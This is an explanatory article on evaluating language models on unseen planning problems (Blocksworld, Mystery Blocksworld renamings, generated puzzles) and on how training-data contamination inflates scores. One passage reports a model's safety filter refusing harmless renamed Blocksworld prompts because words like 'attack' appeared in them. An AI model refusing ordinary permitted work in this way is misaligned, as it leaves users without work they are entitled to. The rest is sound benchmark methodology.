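# Testing language models on planning problems they have not seen, and how training-data contamination distorts the results

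## What a planning test is, and what it means for one to be unseen

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Its problems are set in small worlds with exact rules, so a program can check any proposed answer with certainty. This makes them attractive tests for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn from enormous collections of text. A model that can plan should be able to work out what to do in a world that is new to it. Whether a good score shows this ability depends on what was in the training data.

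In Blocksworld, the most familiar of these worlds, a robot arm moves blocks one at a time until they form the towers specified in the goal. Suppose a model returns a correct list of moves for a puzzle with five blocks. This is a notable result if the model's training data contained no Blocksworld at all, but it shows very little if the data contained thousands of solved Blocksworld puzzles. Nobody can tell which is the case from the list alone.

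Thousands of solved puzzles are easy to produce. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a training set of 3,035 Blocksworld tasks with 3 to 12 blocks. The tasks came from the generator behind PlanBench, a widely used planning test for language models, and the solutions came from a conventional planning program. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) of Google's Gemma 2 9B on several Blocksworld collections, including one of 80,190 plans from random walks and another of 21,851 optimal plans. In both cases the researchers deliberately trained on the puzzles and disclosed it. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models, so they cannot check it directly for what researchers call contamination, the presence of test items, their solutions or close equivalents.

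### A three-block problem and how a program checks the answer

A planning domain defines the kinds of object in a small formal world, the facts that can hold, and the possible actions, each with preconditions and effects. A problem, or instance, is one task in a domain, with particular objects, a starting state and a goal. Researchers write both in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), using separate files so that one domain file can serve any number of problems. *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2025) traces PDDL to the first International Planning Competition (IPC) in 1998. Until then, planning programs had used different input languages, which made them hard to compare.

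In Blocksworld one block can be on another or on the table, a block can be clear (nothing on top of it), and the arm can be empty or holding a block. There are four actions: pick-up takes a block from the table, put-down returns it there, stack sets the held block on another, and unstack lifts a block off the one below. In PDDL, pick-up looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (arm-empty) (on-table ?b) (clear ?b))
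  :effect (and (not (arm-empty)) (not (on-table ?b))
               (not (clear ?b)) (holding ?b)))
```

The variable ?b stands for any block. The arm can pick up a block only if all three preconditions are in the current state, which is simply the set of facts that hold at that moment. The effects marked "not" then leave the set and the others enter it:

new state = (old state − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

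Whatever the action does not mention stays as it was.

Now a problem, with small corrections to an example that Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise give in *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (2025), a survey of language models that write PDDL. There are three blocks. A and B stand on the table, C sits on A, B and C are clear, and the arm is empty. The goal is A on B and B on C. A plan is a sequence of actions that the arm can carry out from the starting state and that ends in a state where the goal holds. Here is one:

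| Step | Action | Facts deleted | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, arm empty | holding C, A clear |
| 2 | put down C | holding C | C on table, C clear, arm empty |
| 3 | pick up B | B on table, B clear, arm empty | holding B |
| 4 | stack B on C | holding B, C clear | B on C, B clear, arm empty |
| 5 | pick up A | A on table, A clear, arm empty | holding A |
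| 6 | stack A on B | holding A, B clear | A on B, A clear, arm empty |

After step 6 the state contains "A on B" and "B on C", so the plan is correct.

The order of the actions matters in this old textbook problem, the Sussman anomaly, where the common mistake is to put A on B as soon as A is free. The plan printed in the survey by Tantakoun and colleagues makes this mistake by stacking A on B and then, at step 5, picking up B with A still on top. A reader can easily miss the error, but a validator, the program that checks plans (usually one called VAL), stops there because "B clear" is no longer in the state. As in the table, the validator tests the preconditions of each action, updates the set of facts and looks for the goal at the end. Checking takes polynomial time, so the effort grows modestly with the length of the plan.

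Katz and colleagues point out that finding a plan is in general PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and that no known method is fast on every case. Classical planners, the search programs that accept any problem written in PDDL, rely on estimates of how far a state is from the goal. The names used in a problem don't affect the search, so it runs the same way if the blocks are called "frogs".

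If a test asks for a shortest plan, checking the answer means ruling out every shorter one. In the example, it is easy to show that six steps are the minimum, since all three blocks must move and each move takes two actions. In general, ruling out shorter plans is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself. Most tests of language models therefore accept any valid plan and report coverage, the share of problems for which the model found one.

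This makes planning convenient for studying contamination. A generator can produce thousands of new problems, and the validator can check the answers without human graders or an answer key.

### A recipe that replaces search

Blocksworld has a weakness as a test because solving its problems requires no search. Katz and colleagues note that a two-stage recipe solves every problem by first taking all the towers apart and putting the blocks on the table, then building the goal towers from the bottom up. Each block comes down at most once and goes up at most once, so the plan never needs more than four actions per block. On the three-block problem, the recipe gives exactly the plan in the table.

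The recipe can be wasteful. If D sits on top of a tower with A on B and B on C, and the goal is the same tower with D on the table, two actions are enough. The recipe takes ten because it takes the whole tower apart and rebuilds it. Finding some plan in Blocksworld is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to do it fast. A coverage figure for Blocksworld therefore reflects a much more demanding test if only shortest plans count than if any plan does.

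A model that has learned the recipe must still keep track of where each block is, and with a hundred blocks a single mistake ruins the plan. This careful bookkeeping is worth measuring, but it is a narrower skill than working out a plan under unfamiliar rules. Katz and colleagues warn against generalising from domains with such recipes to planning as a whole.

The domain is also small at the sizes testers often use. Five labelled blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, which gives about 251,000 pairs of start and goal if the goal fixes the place of every block. Many of these pairs are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the blocks turns one into the other. Counting each group of isomorphic pairs once leaves 2,111 for five blocks, and 2,368 for three, four and five blocks together. The collection of 21,851 optimal plans mentioned above covers the same three sizes and is about nine times as large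 as that combined total. The comparison is inexact because a goal may leave some blocks unmentioned, but a model trained on that collection has probably already seen the structure of a new five-block puzzle.

### How competition domains became training material

Planning researchers worried about testing planners on familiar problems long before language models existed. Derek Long and Maria Fox, who organised the third competition, discuss the problem in *The International Planning Competition Series and Empirical Evaluation of AI Planning Systems*. They describe the aim of much of the field as a general planner, meaning a program that takes a description of any domain and any problem in it, with no advice about which actions are sensible. They warn that good results on the current benchmark domains do not guarantee good results on new ones. Later results support this warning. In *Planner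 Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) reran 29 planners from competitions between 1998 and 2023 on 42 domains. Recent planners did best overall, but on Scanalyzer, a domain from 2008, a planner from 2000 solved all 30 problems, and almost no other planner solved more than 20.

The organisers wrote new domains for each round so that competitors could not tune their programs to them in advance. These domains were designed partly as simplified versions of real tasks and partly to test known weaknesses in planners. Gripper has many interchangeable states, which made it difficult for planners that search forward from the start. The rules on secrecy tightened over time. In the third competition, teams had a short time to study each domain and try sample problems. By 2008, the International Planning Competition required teams to submit their planners before they saw any domain, allowed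 only bug fixes afterwards, and compared the code before and after each fix. *The first learning track of the international planning competition* (Fern, Khardon and Tadepalli, 2011) reports that a separate track that year, for planners that learn from examples, barred changes to code or parameters once the training domains were released. The numeric track of the 2026 International Planning Competition also kept its domains and problems from competitors until the evaluation.

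Secrecy did not keep out every planner that relied on knowledge of particular domains. SGPlan 6 won the 2008 track for actions with durations, but Lequen and colleagues later read its source code, found that it relied on such knowledge, and left the whole SGPlan family out of their comparison. A program with stored knowledge of a domain can score well there without being a better general planner. Contamination raises the same concern about language models.

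The organisers of the International Planning Competition published all the materials from a round once it was over. In 1998 they put the problems, solutions and scoring procedures online and encouraged others to run their own systems on them. The 2023 round introduced seven domains, including a Rubik's Cube and a maze that shifts between moves. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023 International Planning Competition* that the organisers then released all domains, tasks and reference plans, and that six of the seven domains come with a generator for more tasks.

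This openness did little harm to tests of classical planners, which do not learn new domains from the web, and the next competition would bring new domains anyway. Language models learn from public text, so any released domain may end up in their training data. Katz and colleagues single out Blocksworld, Logistics (packages, trucks and aeroplanes) and the grid domains as having publicly available solutions, and Tantakoun and colleagues assume that all modern language models have been trained on some PDDL code. Some researchers now train models on competition domains deliberately. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, for example, covers Logistics as well as Blocksworld. The seven domains from the 2023 competition were unseen for that year's planners, but a model that finished training in 2026 may have been trained on all seven, along with plans that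 solve their problems.

### Three degrees of novelty

A test can be new to a model in more than one way, and studies often use "unseen" to mean different things.

The mildest step is to write new problems in a known domain. The IPC's learning track set a precedent by having systems study a domain and then face unseen tasks from it. Katz and colleagues also propose this approach, and count ready-made generators for more than 60 PDDL domains. They caution that a generator can produce isomorphic problems, so a random split into training and test sets may leave nearly identical problems on both sides. They also caution that splitting by size, with small problems for training and large ones for testing, helps only if the plans grow too. If a test set has 7 to 20 blocks but no plan longer than ten steps, no solution moves more than five blocks, and the test is hardly different from one with fewer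 blocks.

A tester can also obfuscate a domain by replacing names such as "block", "stack" and "clear" with random or misleading words. The structure of the domain stays the same, so a classical planner finds the same plans as before. The best-known example is Mystery Blocksworld.

Writing new rules, as the competition organisers did for each round, takes the most work because someone has to design the domain, make sure its problems have solutions, and keep it away from training data. A domain is novel in this sense if no renaming could turn its rules into those of a known domain.

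### What each degree removes

Contamination takes several forms, some of which matter more here than others. The crudest is an exact copy of a test problem in the training data, perhaps with its solution. This happens even to careful developers. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in one of the model's reinforcement-learning datasets. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

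A semantic duplicate has the same underlying task as a test item but different wording. Filters that look for matching strings mostly miss these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one in the Olmo data for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces set from programming contests. When they applied published filtering methods to the duplicates, no single method removed more than 6.5%. Neither benchmark tests planning, so these percentages do not carry over to planning tests, but a string-matching filter will also miss a Blocksworld problem with its labels switched and its facts reordered. Training on semantic duplicates can raise scores even on test items that have no duplicates in the training data.

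A model can also be familiar with the domain or its solution recipe, even if no particular test problem is in its training data. For example, the training data may contain the Blocksworld rules in hundreds of places, along with the advice to put everything on the table first. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the countermeasures it survives. Its "distributional" category, in which a new item follows an old template, is close to this kind of familiarity. According to the paper, a private test set protects only against direct leaks of its items.

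They list freshly generated problems among the remedies for distributional contamination. That seems too hopeful for Blocksworld, because the same known method solves new problems as easily as published ones. Their other remedy is to choose harmless changes in advance, such as new names or numbers, and to report scores with and without them. This is a better remedy, though a gap between the two scores is evidence of contamination and not proof, as they acknowledge.

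Angulo and colleagues offer a sensible criterion: prior exposure contaminates a score when it lets the system reach that score without using the ability being tested. Whether a recipe for solving every Blocksworld puzzle counts as contamination therefore depends on what the score is meant to show. A model that knows the recipe can rearrange blocks, so the recipe is fair if that is the claim. But it contaminates the score as evidence that the model can plan under rules it has not met, because the model can follow the recipe without having that ability.

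| | Exact copies | Semantic duplicates | Familiarity with the domain or its recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems in a known domain | Removed, after a check for chance repeats | Removed only if no training problem is isomorphic to the new one | Remains |
| New names for known rules | Removed, until someone publishes the renamed version | Remain if the original problem was in training | Remains, but is harder to use |
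| New rules | Removed, until publication | Removed, until publication | Removed for the domain as a whole; parts may still resemble known domains |

Much of the top row depends on problem size. A freshly generated problem with five blocks is probably isomorphic to one in any large Blocksworld collection. With fifty blocks, a chance match is nearly impossible, so the model could have seen only the general method for solving such problems.

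Renaming leaves every structural match with the training data in place but makes it harder to notice. A model that recognizes the problem despite the new names can use what it has learned about stacking blocks, while one that does not must reason from the rules as written. A lower score after renaming is therefore consistent with contamination, but odd names might also hinder a model that never relied on memory. For this reason, Katz and colleagues doubt that renamed domains measure language models reliably.

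Only new rules prevent a model from reusing a solution method it has already learned, and even rules can be more or less new. Every PDDL domain has preconditions and effects, and many involve carrying things from one place to another, so a model has some experience relevant to almost any domain a person is likely to write. A domain about ferrying crystals between moons may turn out to be Logistics with the words changed, in which case it belongs in the middle row of the table, even if its author meant the rules to be new.

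## Renaming experiments: the same rules under unfamiliar names

The easiest way to make a known planning problem look new is to change its names. A short program can rename thousands of problems in seconds, and the old solutions stay correct once the program renames them too. Much of the debate over whether language models plan or recall has depended on experiments of this kind, most of them in Blocksworld.

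### Obfuscating a domain step by step

A PDDL file mixes words that belong to the language, such as "precondition" and "not", with names that somebody chose for the actions, facts and objects. Obfuscation changes only the chosen names. It replaces each old name with the same new name everywhere it occurs, and no two old names share a new one.

A deceptive obfuscation uses real words with misleading associations, while a random one uses meaningless strings. The table shows both sets of names from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023). "Mystery Blocksworld" usually means the deceptive set.

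| Ordinary name | Deceptive name | Random name |
|---|---|---|
| pick up | attack | 1jpkithdyjmlikck |
| put down | succumb | 9big8ruzarkkquyu |
| stack | overcome | 2ijg9q8swj2shjel |
| unstack | feast | xptxjrdkbi3pqsqr |
| clear | province | aqcjuuehivl8auwt |
| on the table | planet | 51nbwlachmfartjn |
| arm empty | harmony | 3covmuy4yrjthijd |
| holding | pain | gk5asm3f7u1fekpj |
| on | craves | 4dmf1cmtyxgsp94g |

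With the deceptive names, the pick-up action from the previous section becomes:

```
(:action attack
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (harmony) (planet ?b) (province ?b))
  :effect (and (not (harmony)) (not (planet ?b))
               (not (province ?b)) (pain ?b)))
```

The three-block problem changes in the same way. Its starting state is now "planet a, planet b, c craves a, province b, province c, harmony", and its goal, A on B and B on C, is now "a craves b" and "b craves c". The six-step plan carries over line by line:

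| Step | Ordinary names | Deceptive names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | feast c from a |
| 2 | put down C | succumb c |
| 3 | pick up B | attack b |
| 4 | stack B on C | overcome b from c |
| 5 | pick up A | attack a |
| 6 | stack A on B | overcome a from b |

Under the random names, step 1 reads "xptxjrdkbi3pqsqr c from a".

It is easy to prove that the renamed plan must work. Write r for the renaming, s for a state and a for an action. The action a is possible in s exactly when r(a) is possible in r(s), because the renaming has treated the preconditions and the facts alike. The same holds for the effects, so

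r(result of a in s) = result of r(a) in r(s)

Applying this at each step shows that a plan is valid exactly when its renamed version is. The new names don't slow a classical planner down either. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) ran the planner Fast Downward on 600 Blocksworld problems under ordinary, deceptive and random names. It solved all 600 each time, in an average of about a quarter of a second per problem.

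### From the 1998 competition to PlanBench

Researchers were renaming planning problems before language models existed. Valmeekam and colleagues note in the 2023 study that Drew McDermott, first author on the original PDDL specification, put disguised domains into the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the planners did not rely on knowledge of any particular domain. The Mystery domain was a delivery problem with limited fuel, but its description used words such as "craves", "pain" and "harmony", so a program with stored advice about trucks could not apply it.

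In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) used the same method to test language models. Their prompts already stated the rules of the domain, so in principle a model needed no outside knowledge. But names like "block" and "pickup" still link the problem to what a model has learned about blocks and picking things up, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the performance depended on that link.

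PlanBench has about 26,250 prompts covering eight kinds of task, from writing a plan to finding the first illegal step in a given one. It includes 600 Blocksworld plan-writing problems with three to five blocks. A generator writes each problem in PDDL, and fixed templates turn it into English. The model's answer is then translated back into PDDL, and VAL checks it. The GitHub release also includes code for making any other renaming, which matters for contamination (see the end of this section).

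### GPT-4 under three sets of names

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model in the 2023 study. The zero-shot prompt contained the rules and the problem, and the one-shot prompt added one solved example. A third prompt used a form of chain-of-thought prompting. Its example showed the whole state before and after every action, and GPT-4 had to answer in the same style. The figures are the number of problems solved out of 600 in a single run.

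| Prompt | Ordinary names | Deceptive names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, zero-shot | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, one-shot | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, chain of thought | 214 | 54 | not tested |
| PDDL, zero-shot | 106 | 3 | not tested |
| PDDL, one-shot | 75 | 17 | not tested |

The results in the top row became famous. GPT-4 solved 35% of the problems under ordinary names, one problem under the first set of unfamiliar names, and none under the second. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching rather than reasoning, "which should be robust to name change".

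The English comparison is flawed because the prompt's format changed along with the names. The ordinary prompt describes the rules in flowing sentences ("I can only pick up or unstack one block at a time"), while the renamed prompts list which facts must be true before each action and which become true or false after it. The PDDL rows don't have this problem, since both versions are PDDL files with the same layout. The score there still fell from 106 to 3, so the names clearly mattered a great deal.

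One problem in the study's appendix shows what went wrong. It has two towers of two blocks, red on blue and yellow on orange, and the goal is to put orange on red. Under ordinary names and with one example, GPT-4 took both towers apart and then put orange on red. This took six steps instead of the four needed, and it is the same method described in the previous section, putting every block on the table and then building. Under random names, GPT-4 produced the right four actions in the right order but applied them to the wrong objects. It removed red from blue, put red down, and then tried to pick up yellow from the table, although yellow was still on orange. The worked example in the prompt used the same four actions in the same order, and GPT-4 seems to have copied that sequence without checking which objects met the preconditions. This is a single case, but it fits the increase from 1 to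 26 solved problems when the prompt included an example.

The 2023 study also tested how close GPT-4's plans were to correct, which a coverage figure does not show. The researchers gave the plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a faulty plan and repairs it. In Blocksworld, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it started from nothing. With deceptive names the figures were 16.1 and 15.8, so starting from GPT-4's plan did not help. Feedback also helped little under deceptive names. In each domain, the researchers took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed and gave it VAL's error reports for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 eventually solved 41 of the 50 under ordinary names and 5 under deceptive ones.

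Chain-of-thought prompting, which had the model write out the states, made almost no difference under ordinary names (206 to 214) but more than doubled the score under deceptive ones (26 to 54 out of 600). That increase is well beyond chance variation, although the study treats it as no significant improvement. It suggests that some failures came from the model losing track of facts with strange names, which has little to do with memory of Blocksworld.

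Newer models of the same general type did not close the gap. In the 2024 study, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 376 of the 600 ordinary problems zero-shot, far more than GPT-4, but only 5 of the deceptive ones. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 356 ordinary problems and no deceptive ones. After two years of progress on Blocksworld, models had barely improved on Mystery Blocksworld. This is better evidence than the original GPT-4 result that the gains depended on the names, since a general improvement in planning should have raised both scores at least somewhat. It doesn't show whether the models had seen PlanBench itself, had seen more Blocksworld in general, or had become better at reasoning about everyday objects.

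### Supplying the translation

If unfamiliar names merely hide a problem that the model knows how to solve, explaining the names should restore its performance. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this in the 2024 study with a prompt that gave the rules under their deceptive names and then explained every fact and action. For example, "harmony" is a codeword for an empty hand, and "object a craves object b" means that block A is on block B. They also suggested in the prompt that the model solve the problem with blocks and then translate the answer back.

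GPT-4 solved 10% of the renamed problems (only the percentage is reported), compared with 35% under ordinary names. Language models translate well between equivalent descriptions, so if GPT-4 could translate the renamed problems back into problems about blocks and then solve them, it should have scored close to 35%.

The result counts against the idea that GPT-4 had a general method for Blocksworld and failed only to recognise where to use it. Even with the dictionary showing where the method applied, GPT-4 still failed nine times out of ten. What it had learned seems to have worked mainly when the problem used the familiar words. But the test also made the task longer, because GPT-4 had to translate the problem, plan, and translate the plan back in one answer, and an error at any stage made the plan invalid. Three separate requests would have been a fairer test of recognition alone. The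 10% is also close to the 9% that GPT-4 reached with chain of thought and no dictionary, so the dictionary may have helped mostly by prompting it to work in steps.

### o1-preview

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Within a week Valmeekam and colleagues had tested it zero-shot on the same 600 problems.

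| Names | Problems solved by o1-preview | Share | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 587 of 600 | 97.8% | 40 seconds |
| Deceptive | 317 of 600 | 52.8% | 83 seconds |
| Random | 224 of 600 | 37.3% | 111 seconds |

The problems in the random row use new strings and a new prompt format, in case the published renaming was in o1's training data. So o1-preview could not have seen these 600 problems in this form, and it solved more than a third of them. GPT-4, also given no solved example, had solved none under random names. The smaller o1-mini fell much lower, from 56.6% under ordinary names to 19.1% under the published renaming and 3.5% under random names.

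In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems with ordinary names and 52% with new random names.

The drop from 52.8% to 37.3% does not show how much contamination had inflated the deceptive score. The random set was also new, used long strings instead of words, and had a different prompt format, and any of these differences could have lowered the score by 15 points. Not all of the failures were faulty plans. In a related test, o1-preview declared 11.5% of the solvable random-name problems impossible, which it never did under ordinary names.

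Later models have closed much of the gap between ordinary and unfamiliar names. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 155 tasks from the 2023 competition's learning track under ordinary names and 146 under new ones. But people still rely on the inference they drew from the early results, and it needs a closer look.

### Does a lower score mean the model was recalling?

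Because the renamed problem is the same problem, the argument goes, a system that reasons from the rules would do equally well on both versions, so a system that does worse on one was not reasoning from the rules. The weak point is the assumption that reasoning from the rules leads to equal performance. This is true of a classical planner, which never reads the names as words, but it may not be true of a system that works through language, and nobody in these studies checked whether it is true of people. In the 2023 study, 39 of 50 volunteers found a valid plan for ordinary Blocksworld problems, but the study reports no such trial with "attack" and "feast". Most readers who try the three-block problem will take longer to solve its deceptive form, even though they haven't memorised any benchmark.

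Ordinary names carry legitimate information. Anyone who reads that A is on B knows at once that A cannot also be on C, that B is not clear, and that a tower has to be built from the bottom up. In the renamed domain, the solver has to work out the same facts from lists of preconditions and effects. The English prompt also defines "clear" as having no other block on top, while the renamed prompt does not define "province", the word that replaces it. Using such knowledge is a normal part of real-world planning, and a model that loses it does worse for a reason unrelated to leaked test items. That loss counts against a claim that the model can plan under arbitrary formal rules, but the renamed score is close to irrelevant to a claim that it can plan sensibly with ordinary objects.

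Misleading names can also make a prompt ambiguous in a way the original was not, because a word like "attack" suggests a meaning that the rules don't support. Such words can even trigger safety filters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro returned no answers on Mystery Blocksworld because its safety filter rated the prompts as possibly dangerous content. Scoring those refusals as failed plans would have measured the filter instead of the model's ability to plan.

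The results also depend heavily on which words the tester picks. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 20 renamings of Blocksworld, the first of which is the published set that uses "attack" and "feast". In one renaming, "connect" stands for stack and "disconnect" for unstack, so a reader can still tell from the names that the two actions are opposites. In another, picking up a block is "release", putting it down is "grasp", stacking is "separate" and unstacking is "combine", so every name means the opposite of what its action does. A score on one renaming combines the effect of unfamiliar names in general with the effect of those particular words, and testing several renamings is the obvious way to separate the two.

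Ordinary words can also mislead. o1-preview's justification for one wrong plan was that A counted as being "on top" of C because A was on B and B was on C. Ordinary English allows that reading, but the rules of the problem don't.

However, GPT-4 and o1-preview both did worse with random strings than with misleading words, so ambiguity cannot fully explain the results. Random strings have no meaning that could mislead a model, so they should have been easier if misleading words were the main obstacle.

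Random strings add a separate difficulty because language models read text as tokens, which are chunks that occur often in the training data. A common word such as "stack" is usually a single token, while "2ijg9q8swj2shjel" breaks into many small, mostly unrelated pieces. The model has to keep these pieces together, tell one 16-character string from eight others, and copy the right one exactly each time it names an action. The published prompt makes this unnecessarily harder by writing the string for "on" partly in capitals in the rules and in lower case in the problem. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split the two spellings differently.

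Shorter symbols avoid most of this. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), which varies the names by degrees, replaces "on" with "pred7" and "stack" with "act3". These names are meaningless but easy to read and copy. A sharp fall in performance with names like these would be better evidence that a model depends on familiar words than a fall with 16-character strings.

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, the conference version of the paper on rigour in planning research, that a harder benchmark can combine several skills in one score, such as parsing the text, modelling the domain and planning in it, which hides which skill failed. They recommend controlled variants that isolate one skill at a time. For renaming, one useful variant would be a renamed version of a domain that was new to begin with. The model could not have memorised the original domain,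 so any fall in its score must come from the names themselves, and only a larger fall when Blocksworld is renamed would point to recall. Fine-tuned models offer another check, because their trainers know exactly which names the models have seen.

A high score after renaming is easier to interpret than a low one. The 224 problems that o1-preview solved were written in strings created only a few days earlier, so it cannot have been repeating plans it had read. It may still have recognised Blocksworld, but only from the rules in the prompt. A low score could mean that the model had relied on memorised plans, that it could no longer use common sense about the original names, that the new words confused it, or that the strings were awkward to process. The GPT-4 experiments do not show how much each of these contributed.

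### Models that write programs do not always need the names

*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) complicates the simple explanation. The researchers asked models for Python programs that would solve any problem in a given domain, rather than for plans. Some programs were policies, which pick the next action in each state. Others were value functions, which guide a conventional search by estimating how far a state is from the goal. The models were DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Google's Gemini. Each model wrote ten programs of each kind per domain, and the researchers kept the one that did best on ten small training problems. They then ran it on 90 larger test problems in each of ten domains from the 2023 competition, including Blocksworld.

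With ordinary names, the policies solved 563 of the 900 test problems, slightly more than the 557 solved by LAMA, a leading classical planner. Chen and colleagues then replaced every name with a short symbol, so that "(at dog kitchen)" became "(p2 o1 o3)", and repeated the experiment. They counted a domain as changed if the number of problems solved differed by at least three between the two versions.

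Value functions did better without meaningful names in three domains and worse in two. Policies did better in one domain and much worse in two, Blocksworld and Satellite. In three other domains (Ferry, Miconic and Spanner), the policies solved all 90 problems with meaningless symbols. Chen and colleagues think this challenges the view that language models plan only through the meanings of words and memorised solutions, but they call for more experiments before drawing a firm conclusion.

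The finding does not overturn the GPT-4 results, because the task differed in almost every way. The models were newer and the symbols were short. Each model wrote a program for the computer to run, so it never had to track a long chain of states or copy names without error. The researchers also kept the best of 30 attempts, so a model could get most of them wrong and still do well. These differences suggest that much of the damage from renaming occurs while a model carries out a plan step by step in text, and less while it works out what the rules allow.

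The study is less clear as evidence about contamination. All ten domains were public, and a capable model might recognise Ferry from the structure of its rules even with different symbols. Blocksworld, probably the most heavily documented of the ten, was one of the two domains where the policies' performance fell most, which may point to contamination. But performance also fell heavily in Satellite, and two domains are too few to support a conclusion.

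### When the disguise is public

Renaming protects a test only while the new names are secret or at least rare, and the names in Mystery Blocksworld are neither. The PlanBench prompts have been on GitHub for years, and several papers print them in full with correct plans. The appendix of the 2024 study gives the complete mapping from names such as "attack" and "feast" back to the original Blocksworld terms, so a model trained on that appendix has seen the translation. Researchers still use the published sets. For instance, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) uses both the 600 Blocksworld problems and the Mystery set from the earlier releases.

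A rise in Mystery Blocksworld scores from one model to the next, like a rise in ordinary Blocksworld scores, may therefore come from exposure to the test material in training rather than from better planning. Testers could easily remove that doubt by using new names for every evaluation, since PlanBench includes the code to generate them. They can also check for exposure directly by running several new renamings beside the published one, with the same prompt format and names of similar length. A model that does clearly better with "attack" and "feast" than with several new sets of equally misleading words has probably seen the published names before.

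## New problems in known domains: how recent models perform

Testers can also generate unpublished problems in a well-known domain while keeping its original names, whereas renaming keeps the problem and changes its words.

The newest results of this kind are close to perfect. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested seven models on freshly generated sliding puzzles, in which numbered tiles move one at a time through a single gap. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved the puzzle in all 960 attempts, without running code or receiving feedback. Eleven months earlier, the best model in a similar study on a smaller board had solved 30%. Models improved a lot in that time, but the two teams also generated their puzzles differently, which affects what the scores mean.

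### How a problem generator works

A PDDL domain file defines the actions but not the situations in which they make sense. The Blocksworld rules, for example, don't forbid a starting state in which a block sits on top of itself. A generator is a program that produces only sensible problems, and for Blocksworld it can be very short. It shuffles a given number of blocks into a row, then cuts the row at random places to form the towers of the starting state. It does the same to get the goal, discards the pair if the two arrangements are identical, and writes everything out as PDDL facts. Every problem has a solution because the arm can turn any arrangement of blocks into any other.

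Other domains need more care. Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, had a language model write generators for the ten domains of the 2023 competition's learning track, and ran a fixed series of checks on the output. The program has to run and finish in time, and the file it produces has to parse and contain the requested number of objects. The goal must not already hold at the start, the problem must obey the domain's unwritten rules (for example, a truck is in exactly one place), and a plan should exist.

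Checking that a plan exists can be as hard as finding one. Müller and colleagues use a faster test, a standard estimate of the distance to the goal, calculated as if actions never delete any facts. If the goal is unreachable even under this assumption, the problem has no solution. But as they note, a problem can pass the test and still have no solution. Suppose a truck has fuel for one trip and its deliveries need two. No valid plan exists, but the problem passes because the estimate treats fuel as unlimited.

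One way to make sure a puzzle can be solved is to build it backwards. Cheng and Ling started from the solved board and made legal moves away from it, so reversing those moves solves the puzzle. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025), from eleven months earlier, shuffled the tiles at random and kept the boards that passed a parity test. This quick calculation identifies the half of all arrangements from which legal moves can reach the goal.

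Excluding unsolvable problems from a test makes scores easier to interpret, but the test then can't measure whether a model recognises that no plan exists. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) included ten unsolvable tasks in a set of 50. When required to write a complete plan, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. The systems recognised the unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts. The four models tested included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

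A generator also produces only a limited range of problems. Müller and colleagues found that the competition's own Blocksworld generator tends to produce problems with a small number of towers. Their replacement varied the number much more and scored about nine times as high on their measure of diversity.

They also give an example of what testing on a narrow range of problems can miss. An earlier project had used a language model to write a Python program for the Satellite domain, in which satellites point instruments at targets and take images. The program solved 80 to 100% of ordinary generated problems, but far fewer when every satellite began with an instrument already switched on. It had a bug that none of its training problems had triggered, and new problems from the same source, however many, would not have triggered it either.

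### Repeats, and size without difficulty

The smaller a problem is, the more likely a generator is to produce the isomorphic repeats that Katz and colleagues warn about. One-passenger problems in Miconic, a competition domain about an elevator, are an extreme case. The plan is always to go to the passenger's floor, let them in, go to their destination and let them out. A generator can write thousands of these problems that differ only in their floor numbers, and if a model has seen one, the others are effectively not new to it.

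A tester can find repeated problems by relabelling the objects of every problem in a standard order and comparing the results. This works only for problems the tester can obtain, which excludes the training data of most commercial models. For those models, the tester can only judge how likely a match is.

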